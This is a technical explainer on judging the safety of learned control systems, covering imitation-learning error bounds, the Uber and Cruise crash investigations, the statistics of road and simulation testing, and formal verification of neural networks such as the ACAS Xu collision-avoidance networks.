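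After this training, *e* describes mistakes in the situations that the network itself reaches, and the limit on the added cost becomes roughly:

*u* × *e* × *T*

Here *u* is the most damage, measured in steps, that a single mistake could do if the expert took over immediately afterwards. If the expert could always keep the damage to three steps, and *e* is still 0.01, the limit is 3 steps instead of 100. If the mistake sends the car over a cliff, no expert can repair it, so *u* may be as large as *T* and the guarantee is no better than before.

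The researchers tested the method on a racing game with a track that floats in space. With plain imitation, the kart kept falling off no matter how many laps the human expert recorded, because the laps were much alike and contained few examples of recovery. After 15 one-lap rounds of training with the new method, it never fell off. Falling off is harmless in a game, but training this way on a real road would mean letting a half-trained network drive into danger, so developers need a simulator, a closed track or a very alert safety driver.

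Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that errors in plain imitation can grow in proportion to *T* rather than *T*². Their proof requires that training use a suitable measure of error, that the expert always act the same way in the same situation, and that a single network capable of matching the expert handle all the steps. However, robots choose steering angles and motor speeds from a continuous range, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a naturally stable system.

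These are worst cases, and results in practice are often better. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, a simulated walking robot did no worse relative to its expert on longer runs than on shorter ones. Demonstrations that cover a wide range of situations also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies: having the network choose several actions at a time and collecting more varied demonstrations.

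### Tempe, March 2018

Investigators have traced two serious crashes almost second by second. In the first, an Uber test car hit a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
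|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, standing still, then as one travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her |
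| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown |

The car hit her at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h). Its sensors had first detected her from about 107 metres away, which was early enough for it to stop. At the hardest braking the software allowed, a car at its speed needs about 28 metres to stop once the brakes are fully on.

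Developers usually give object recognition to learned networks, and here the recognition was poor. Ordinary design decisions made the error deadly. Each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily across the road. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

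Uber's engineers had programmed the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. When the delay ended, the software still did not brake hard, because it could no longer avoid the crash and was designed to brake hard only when that would prevent one. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to prevent possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

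Uber's management had reason to expect people crossing between junctions, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators reported occasionally meeting such people. The NTSB named the inattention of the car's operator as the probable cause, and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

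Machine learning played a significant part in the death. The software delayed braking because the system produced false alarms, so perception errors had already shaped the written rules. But a better rule for keeping an object's history might have saved her even with the same unreliable labels.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman who had stopped in a crosswalk in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about 6 metres underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

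*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructed the events from reports that Cruise had commissioned. The woman had first walked across the taxi's lane. A learned component predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so the taxi sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while she was still in front of it. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility, so it took no precautions.

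After a Nissan hit a pedestrian, the Cruise taxi's software tracked her only intermittently. She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent, the engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, calculated that braking when she entered the lane would have avoided contact, although Cruise's summary described the impact as unavoidable. The software sent its braking command about half a second after she entered the lane. Few human drivers could have reacted within that time, though some might have slowed when they saw her standing in the next lane.

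The most harmful decision came after the impact. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact and was programmed to pull over after one. Because of a map error, it also did not recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. The taxi moved off about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, before any remote worker could assess the scene. A camera showed the woman's legs throughout. The taxi finally stopped because one of its wheels was slipping. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

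The learned part of the system predicted her path, and learned perception probably contributed to the taxi losing track of her. Engineers chose to have the taxi move after a collision without waiting for human approval. Pulling over was a fallback meant to reduce danger, but it made her injuries worse.

Cruise's managers mishandled the aftermath. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated at the company's request, and Cruise (2024) filed the findings with a California regulator. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Its representatives did not mention the dragging to the officials. They played, or tried to play, a video that showed it, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

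### Failure without a broken part

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Koopman notes that Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise taxi either. He attributes such accidents to "functional insufficiencies", meaning the parts work as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation.

Engineers usually look for hazards by listing the ways each component can break and tracing the effects. They then add backups. If each of two independent sensors fails once in a thousand hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a million hours. This analysis does not obviously cover a network that labels a white lorry as sky, because nothing in the network has broken. A second copy of the network does not help, because it will give the same wrong answer to the same picture. A different type of sensor may help if it does not fail in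 the same conditions.

Code coverage has a similar limitation. It measures how much of a program the tests have run, including each branch of its "if" statements. In a hand-written program, a branch often corresponds to a situation, so an untested branch suggests an untested situation. A neural network runs much the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so one photograph of an empty road can exercise nearly all of its code without testing how it responds to a child or a fallen tree. That response depends on the numbers the network learned in training, which code coverage does not examine.

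Engineers could check those numbers against a written specification if one existed, but the National Academies observe that a learned component is in effect specified by its training data. No data set contains every possible input, so the specification always has gaps. Written programs can have gaps too. Uber's software had no proper rule for people crossing between junctions, and code coverage could not have revealed this because it measures only existing code.

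### Updates and fleets

The National Academies conclude that developers must keep collecting data and retraining their systems because an open world keeps producing new things. Each retraining can cause new failures, because a network uses many of the same numbers for all its inputs. Training that improves its recognition of scooters, for example, may make it worse at recognising wheelchairs. Comparing the network before and after retraining may show millions of changed numbers with no indication of which ones matter, whereas comparing two versions of a written program shows programmers which lines have changed.

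Improving a network can disrupt the software around it. If engineers have tuned a braking rule to one network's false alarms, the rule may respond too late or too often when that network is replaced. Systems that keep learning during use are even harder to check, because their behaviour changes without a new release. The ICRC mentions a chatbot that learned from its users and soon produced extremist statements.

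A software update usually goes to a whole fleet, and so does any fault in it. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. Cruise stated that with the new software the taxi would have stayed where it was (quoted in National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, 2025). All those vehicles had the faulty response, and one unusual collision revealed it. A fault with a more common trigger, such as a city's first snowfall, could affect hundreds of cars in one morning.

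### Instructions and common sense

Robots that take instructions in ordinary language can also misunderstand what someone wants. For example, the robot in *VLA-REPLICA* rarely counted its button presses correctly. One likely reason is that such models choose their movements largely from the latest camera images, and a button may look the same after two presses as after three. The robot can therefore move smoothly while doing the wrong thing.

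People also leave most of what they take for granted out of their instructions. Someone who asks a robot to clear the table will not tell it to keep the knife away from the toddler or to put out the candle before moving it. In 2019 the ICRC observed that image-recognition software could label an object without understanding what it was. Newer robot models are also trained on text, so they can link a candle with fire. But the people who demonstrate movements for them have little reason to stage dangerous situations. A model may therefore describe a hazard correctly but still fail to avoid it when moving the robot.

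Most published results do not measure this danger. The success rates in *LM-X* and *VLA-REPLICA*, for example, count finished tasks. If a robot put a towel on a hot stove when asked, that would count as a success. A higher success rate could make a robot more dangerous, because it would carry out bad instructions more reliably. Safety tests therefore have to include tasks the robot should refuse or interrupt, and count how often it does. People may also manipulate these models into unsafe actions.

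### Rules and people fail too

People can read hand-written software and still fail to predict what it will do. In both crashes, hand-written rules caused much of the harm. People also performed badly. The Nissan's driver hit a pedestrian without braking first, then fled, and Uber's operator was looking at a phone.

Failures of learned software can be harder to predict than human errors and harder to fix than faulty rules. People know roughly how other people go wrong, so a cyclist gives more room to a driver who is looking at a phone. A network may handle heavy traffic well and then mistake a cat for a football, and nothing in its earlier behaviour would warn a bystander. Investigators who find a faulty rule can often rewrite it and trace what else depends on it, as Uber's engineers could with the rule that discarded tracking history. For a faulty network, developers usually collect more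 examples and retrain, which may change its behaviour elsewhere.

Human mistakes are also mostly independent, since one tired driver does not make thousands of others tired. Copies of a network have the same faults, but a software update can correct a fault in every car, whereas a driver who learns from a crash improves only their own driving. This advantage is greatest when developers find the fault before it hurts anyone. If they find it only through crashes, a larger fleet exposes more people to the fault before it is corrected.

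## How much testing would show that it is safe enough?

Developers can look for faults before release by running the system and counting its failures, but basic statistics limits what such a count can show.

Suppose that a car has probability *p* of a fatal failure in any one mile, that *p* never changes, and that what happens in one mile has no effect on the next. The probability of driving *n* miles without a fatal failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Let *p* be the highest rate that a regulator would tolerate. Engineers usually choose *n* so that a car at that limit would get through the test only 5 per cent of the time:

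(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. If a car passes, we can say "with 95% confidence" that its failure rate is below *p*, meaning that a car with a failure rate of *p* or higher would have passed at most one time in twenty. This is different from a 95% probability that the car is safe.

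Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, applied the formula to US roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013:

3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

Many safe cars would fail this test. Because *n* is 3 ÷ *p*, a car exactly at the limit causes three deaths on average during the test, whatever the limit is. A car twice as safe causes 1.5 on average and has only a 22 per cent chance of causing none. Even a car ten times as safe fails about a quarter of the time. Safety drivers can prevent some of the deaths, but then engineers have to estimate what the car would have done alone.

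Showing that a car is slightly *better* than people takes far more driving, because chance can hide a small difference. Suppose the car's true death rate is 20 per cent below the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, people would cause about 54 deaths and the car about 43. A count of 43 typically varies by chance by about its square root, 6.6, and 95 per cent confidence requires a gap of 1.645 times that, or about 11 deaths. The expected gap is also about 11, so the car would have only an even chance of passing. Kalra and Paddock calculate that raising that chance to 80 per cent would take 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the same hundred cars. For an improvement of only 5 per cent, they calculate 215 billion miles.

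The human rate is uncertain. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, so the failure-free requirement could be from 214 to 272 million miles. Comparing the car with careful drivers, as the new UN rules do, raises the requirement further. If careful drivers cause half as many deaths per mile, the car has to drive twice as far.

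### One failure in a billion hours

The formula works equally well for hours, so it also covers the European Commission's indicative figure and the aviation target.

| Limit to be shown | Failure-free testing needed | Time for 100 vehicles running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| US rate of reported crashes | 1.6 million miles | 1 month |
| US rate of reported injuries | 3.9 million miles | 2 months |
| US rate of road deaths | 275 million miles | 12.5 years |
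| One death per 10 million hours | 30 million hours | 34 years |
| One catastrophic failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 3,400 years |

Two papers from 1993, neither about machine learning, argued that testing alone could never establish the reliability that aviation requires. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one.

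Even if a program keeps improving as developers fix its faults, testing it until it is safe enough can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

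Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing made failures less than four times as rare. Testers find the frequent faults first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and helps less. The paper also gives a simple rule for someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing:

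probability of *t* more hours without failure = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failing is one half, and the chance that it will run a million more is about one in a thousand.

Different teams can also write separate versions of a program that vote on the output, but this gives very high reliability only if the versions fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which the failures were not independent, and explain that some inputs are hard for everyone. A sign half covered in snow is likely to confuse two separately trained networks for the same reason. Butler and Finelli add that nobody can confirm independence at this level by experiment, because that would again mean waiting for extremely rare events.

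The software may still be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex products have proved extremely reliable over years of use by many customers. They also defend the aviation target as reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure over 30 years. They object that nobody can know from testing, before a product is in use, that it has met the target.

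### Snow, new cities and new software

The formula gives the minimum amount of testing, and it assumes that each mile is a separate trial. A hundred taxis running the same software in the same snowstorm are closer to one trial than to a hundred. Suppose a city has three snowy days a year, and on each of them the software either works in every car or fails in every car. To show that it fails on fewer than 1 per cent of such days, the operator needs about 300 snowy days without a failure, which would take about a century in that city, however many cars the operator runs. Testing in snowier cities would be faster, but the results would apply only if their streets and drivers were similar enough.

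The formula also assumes that conditions and software stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program is reliable only in a particular environment, and that engineers had no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment to another. They also warn that there is no upper limit on the harm a bad fix can do, so on the strictest view, the count of test miles must restart after every update. A hundred cars that receive new software each month drive about 1.8 million miles per version. That is just enough to check the crash rate, but less than a hundredth of the miles needed to check the death rate.

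In practice nobody discards all the earlier evidence, so somebody has to decide how much it counts. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, adapted a method that insurers use for drivers with short records. It gives a city's own crash rate a weight *Z* between 0 and 1 and fills in the rest with the average of all cities:

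estimate = *Z* × city's own rate + (1 − *Z*) × average rate

Jang applied it to 648 crashes of Waymo's driverless taxis in four US cities. Phoenix had the most driving, about 47 million miles, but its own crash rate still got a weight of only 0.46. That rate was 2.9 crashes per million miles and the average was 5.6, so the estimate for Phoenix is 4.4. Austin's rate, based on 7 million miles, got a weight of 0.12. The weights are low partly because crash rates also varied within each city, between software versions and from one quarter to the next.

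Jang then hid each city in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Treating all cities as identical gave by far the worst predictions. A more complex model that used maps and census data to learn which cities are alike did no better than one that assumed cities differ at random. Jang estimates that it would take about a dozen cities to tell whether the more complex model helps.

For cities where the taxis had no record, the model's 95 per cent ranges were extremely wide. Miami's ran from 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles. The central estimates for new cities, between 0.7 and 1.2, are lower than the rate in any city observed, so an insurer should doubt them. They are probably low because the formula for a new city omits the effect of the software version, and the version involved in about 99 per cent of the crashes raises the model's rate roughly sixfold. Because nearly all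 the data fall under one version label, the study also provides little evidence about the effect of an update.

### Counting lesser events

Crashes are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, proposed measuring safety by crashes, since seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from becoming fatal when no human is driving. About a million miles would then be enough. Thomas (2016), in a reply with the same title, added that the cars must meet the same range of situations as the human drivers they are compared with, and equally often.

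Crashes are a useful proxy for deaths only if the machine's crashes are about as deadly as those of human drivers, who in the US have about 174 reported crashes for every death. A learned controller might avoid nearly all the small collisions that people have while parking or queueing, but occasionally fail to detect a lorry at motorway speed. If it had a tenth as many crashes as people but each was twenty times as likely to kill, its death rate would be double the human one. Injuries are therefore a better proxy than crashes, and serious injuries are better still, but more severe events are rarer, so the test would have to be longer.

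Developers have also counted disengagements, the times a safety driver takes over. These are common, and a falling trend helps a company plan its testing. But drivers take over less as they come to trust the car, so the number can fall without the car becoming any safer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) advises against basing safety claims on such trends.

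### Simulated miles

According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation by 2020. If simulated miles counted the same as real ones, 10 billion of them without a death would support the claim that the death rate is at most 0.03 per 100 million miles, about 1/36 of the rate for human drivers.

Simulated tests are weaker evidence than real ones because they all share the simulator's mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt was now whether the simulated surroundings were right, and whether the program that judges each result as a pass or a fail was correct.

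A small doubt of this kind can outweigh any number of miles. Suppose an engineer sees a 1 per cent chance that the simulator leaves out a hazard that would kill one person per million miles. That doubt alone adds an expected

0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile,

which is about the human death rate. Another 10 billion simulated miles would not reduce it, because the hazard is not there to be met.

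Engineers can reduce the doubt by checking the simulator's braking distances and camera noise against measurements, replaying recorded near misses, and seeing whether it predicts the results of new track tests. The predicted rate of fatal crashes is much harder to check, because that requires a record of real ones. Even the Delft team's simulator predicted its drones' crashes less well than their lap times.

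### Looking for failures on purpose

Most simulated miles, like most real ones, are uneventful, so engineers also use programs that search for failures. In adaptive stress testing, an algorithm varies the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise, and earns reward when a plausible combination makes the vehicle fail. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used this and a related method on a commercial self-driving truck system. Both found failures where random testing had found none, and the researchers could then identify patterns of sensor noise common to those failures. These searches help engineers fix faults, but they don't give a failure rate, and a search that finds no failures may have missed some.

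Importance sampling turns a deliberate search into an estimate. Engineers make dangerous situations far more common in the simulation and then correct for having done so. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied it to human drivers who change lanes in front of an automated car. For a simplified example, suppose one lane change in 100,000 is a dangerously close cut-in. The simulator makes it one in two, which is 50,000 times too often, so each resulting crash counts as only 1/50,000 of a crash. If 1,000 simulated lane changes produce 20 crashes, all after close cut-ins, the estimate is:

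20 × (1 ÷ 50,000) ÷ 1,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁷, or one crash in 2.5 million lane changes.

Random simulation would take an average of 2.5 million lane changes to produce one crash. In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, a study of automated-vehicle safety, Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) needed 43 times fewer samples than random testing to estimate the crash rate to within 10 per cent. They needed over 600 times fewer to estimate how often a network misreads traffic signs.

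The estimate is accurate only if the engineers know which situations are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes in one *ordinary* lane change in a million, perhaps because of a reflection on wet asphalt. The true rate is then 3.5 times the estimate, but the engineers wouldn't notice, because the 500 or so ordinary lane changes in the simulation would almost certainly not include such a crash. The figure of one close cut-in per 100,000 also has to come from real traffic, and if it is three times too low, the estimate will be too. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of the method on events as rare as one in a billion inside AI models, where they had independent estimates to compare with, but nobody has such estimates for deaths caused by a new car.

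*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes building sampling into regulation. An authority would set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs. Testers would then add small random changes to sample inputs and calculate how often the network goes wrong. The calculation assumes that certain confidence scores from the network follow a bell curve, after a mathematical adjustment if necessary, and uses the curve's tail to estimate how often rare failures occur. This method can show that a network withstands slight noise in familiar pictures, but it does not cover kinds of objects missing from those pictures.

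### Adding what engineers already know

The failure-free formula uses no evidence about the car except the test results. Developers normally have other evidence, such as design reviews and the record of simpler safety systems on board. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test results. An assessor states a degree of belief before the test, called the prior, and updates it with the results. But a convenient prior may contain optimistic assumptions that nobody can justify.

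Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by asking the assessor for only one or two beliefs and assuming the worst about everything else. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the assessor is 90 per cent sure before road testing that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The worst case for the other 10 per cent is a car only just more dangerous than human drivers, because it could drive a long way without a death, whereas a much more dangerous car would soon cause one.

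The odds that the car is safe therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1. Each death-free mile favours the safe car slightly, and *n* such miles multiply the odds by about e^(*pn*), where *p* is the human death rate:

9 × e^(*pn*) = 19, so *n* ≈ ln(19 ÷ 9) ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. But an assessor who starts only 10 per cent sure needs 476 million miles, and one who starts 95 per cent sure needs none. The result depends heavily on the prior, so the assessor must be able to defend that prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on backup systems that use no machine learning and are simple enough to verify. The method also requires far more miles than the classical approach once people have died. After 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles, about sixteen times the classical figure, to show a death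 rate 20 per cent below the human one.

The same approach shows how much further testing an update needs. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, it needs 19 million more, and at 80 per cent it needs 170 million, well over twice what the old version needed. The same calculation applies to a new city. A developer who can show that an update changes little therefore avoids a lot of driving, but this is hard to show for a retrained network.

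### Claims that testing can support

Testing works well where occasional failures are acceptable. For a farm vehicle in an empty, fenced field, one failure per 1,000 miles might be acceptable. Testers could show that the vehicle meets this limit by driving it 3,000 miles without a failure, or fewer than 1,000 if they have strong prior evidence. On public roads, a developer with a hundred cars can show before release that crashes and injuries are no more frequent than with human drivers, if the software stays the same for a month or two and the test routes resemble those the cars will drive in service.

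Measuring death rates takes a much larger fleet. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, so an operator can now collect evidence on this scale, but only by carrying the public. A regulator who required the evidence before allowing public rides would therefore never receive it. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot projects and rules that change as evidence comes in. For example, 27.5 million miles without a death would show that the death rate is less than ten times the human rate, and the regulator could then allow more cars. This compromise is sensible, though passengers and pedestrians in the early stages bear a risk that nobody has measured yet.

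Testing the whole system cannot feasibly show that it fails only once in a billion hours, and better statistics will not change that. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the system so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable. British guidelines for nuclear plants at the time never assumed a failure rate below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software when it had to act, and 30,000 trials without a failure can support a claim of that rate. Suppose a safeguard that reliable backs up a learned controller that fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, a rate that could be shown by testing a hundred machines for about four months. Together they would fail once in a billion hours, as long as the safeguard is no more likely to fail when the controller does. No feasible amount of testing could establish that condition, so the evidence for it has to come from the design.

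## Can its behaviour be proved safe in advance?

A test checks one input at a time, but a controller that reads continuous measurements has infinitely many possible inputs. Formal verification can cover all of them by proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a precisely stated requirement for every input in a given set.

To prove that a car will never hit the vehicle ahead, an engineer needs a requirement, such as "the gap never falls below two metres", and a model of the controller. The engineer also needs a model of the world, including how quickly the brakes slow the car and what the vehicle ahead might do. If the controller is a trained network, its model can be exact apart from rounding errors, because the network is already a mathematical formula. The requirement and the model of the world are much harder to get right.

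### Bounding a small network by hand

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, *z*), leaving a positive number unchanged and replacing a negative one with zero.

Suppose a car is *x* metres to the right of the centre of its lane, with negative numbers for the left. A tiny network with two such units computes how strongly to steer back:

*a* = max(0, *x*)

*b* = max(0, −*x*)

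*y* = *a* + *b*

The requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.5 while the car is within a metre of the centre, that is, while *x* is between −1 and 1. The simplest method passes this interval through the network one unit at a time. It shows that *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1, so *y* must lie between 0 and 2. That range extends above 1.5, so the method does not prove that the requirement is met.

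The network does meet the requirement. *a* reaches 1 only when the car is a metre to the right, and *b* only when it is a metre to the left, so they can't both be 1. The bound is loose because the method treats *a* and *b* as if they were independent. Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this:

- If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *b* is 0 and *y* is between 0 and 1.
- If *x* is between −1 and 0, then *a* is 0 and *y* is between 0 and 1.

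Every input belongs to one of these cases, so *y* never exceeds 1 and the proof is complete.

Splitting soon becomes expensive, because each unit that could be either zero or positive can double the number of cases. With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Newer verifiers therefore tighten the bounds first, using sloping lines instead of fixed intervals. For *x* between −1 and 1, *a* is never above (*x* + 1) ÷ 2 and *b* is never above (1 − *x*) ÷ 2. Adding these gives:

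*y* ≤ (*x* + 1) ÷ 2 + (1 − *x*) ÷ 2 = 1

The *x* cancels out because the lines record how each unit depends on the input, so this example needs no splitting. In larger networks the lines give inexact bounds, and verifiers split only where the bounds are still too loose. Combining bounds with splitting in this way is called branch and bound.

### The collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied formal verification to networks developed for a real aircraft system, ACAS Xu, which warns unmanned aircraft of possible collisions and advises them how to turn. Its developers had stored the best advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft computers had enough memory. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

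Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes five measurements: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still go wrong on inputs between those tested.

The Reluplex program searches for an input that breaks a requirement. It starts with trial values for all the units and lets some of them temporarily violate the max(0, *z*) rule. It then repairs these violations one by one, and splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it several times. If it exhausts every case without finding such an input, the requirement holds.

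Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to check ten requirements. Two of them forbid "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Both held on all 42 networks tested, and proving them for all 42 took about 8 hours and 3.5 hours of computing respectively. A requirement about distant, slower aircraft held on 41 networks, which took about 110 hours, but Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. One requirement took 50 hours to prove for a single network. Reluplex also found an input for which a network's advice contradicted the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

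Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. A suggested violation is easy to check, because one only has to run the network on it. But nobody knows a method that always finds a violation, or rules one out, in a time that grows manageably with the size of the network. The proof shows that ReLU networks can encode a famously hard logic puzzle, which asks whether a long list of conditions of the form "*p* or *q* or *r*" can all be true together. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single unit can evaluate one such condition:

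1 − max(0, 1 − (*p* + *q* + *r*))

The output is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every such puzzle. This result concerns the hardest cases, and many practical ones are much easier. For example, Reluplex never went more than 69 splits deep on networks with 300 units.

### What verifiers can handle now

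Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools for the next round and 3,373 queries in its main track. Each query pairs a network with a requirement and a time limit.

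The ACAS Xu queries have become routine. Three tools answered all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per query, so the whole set would take each tool at most six hours. A developer could therefore repeat all the proofs after each retraining, whereas road testing may have to start over.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses sloping lines with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 94 per cent of the main track. Its results varied widely between types of network:

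| Networks | Requirement | Proved | Violation found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Ten rules about advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier with 138 million parameters | Label survives small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier for 200 kinds of object | Same | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two small vision transformers | Same | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road-sign classifiers | Same | 0 | 36 | 9 |

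Levy and Perl put the practical limit of such proofs at a few thousand neurons, but the second row shows that this limit is out of date. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers have only about 70,000 parameters each, but they use operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. In the road-sign result, which matters most for driving, the tool found small pixel changes that altered the label in 36 of 45 cases and could not prove the requirement in any of the other nine.

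Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool reported a proof for all 200 vision-transformer queries, 77 more than the winner. The organisers of that test had removed most queries with a known violation, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers model the network with exact numbers while the computer that runs it rounds them. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

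A yes-or-no proof also doesn't give a failure rate. If a requirement fails for some inputs, an engineer will want to know what share of inputs that is. Levy and Perl report that this share can be calculated exactly for networks the size of ACAS Xu, but that the calculation ran for more than 24 hours on slightly larger ones.

### From the network to the machine

The ACAS Xu proofs show that a network will not report "clear of conflict" in certain dangerous situations, but an aircraft that follows the network's advice might still collide. Katz and colleagues left the question of whether the advice prevents collisions to later work.

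Answering it requires a proof about the closed loop, in which the controller's action changes the situation that it meets next. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe each step roughly as follows:

next state = state + (natural motion + effect of the command + disturbance) × time step

The verifier starts with the set of all possible initial states and computes a set that contains every state the machine could reach after one step. It repeats this up to a fixed time limit. The machine is safe for that period if none of the sets overlaps the unsafe region. Engineers may also require the machine to reach its goal in time.

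The sets can grow until they are useless. Suppose a controller steers a car halfway back to the centre of its lane at each step. If the car starts within a metre of the centre, it is within a millimetre after ten steps. A crude verifier bounds the position between −1 and 1 and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5, then adds them to get −1.5 to 1.5. This ignores the fact that the correction always points towards the centre. The interval grows by half at every step, so after ten steps the verifier can only guarantee that the car is within 58 metres of the centre.

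Some tools avoid this by describing the network and the physics in one shared mathematical form, but they tend to handle only small networks. Others analyse the two separately and can handle larger networks, but their bounds are looser. Akinwande and colleagues treat the sequence of steps as one large graph and apply branch and bound to the whole graph, so that the bounds reflect how each step depends on earlier ones. Their tool considerably improved on earlier results. They still describe scalability as the central obstacle, since leading tools cannot yet handle the network sizes and physics of real autonomous machines.

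### Certificates without a time limit

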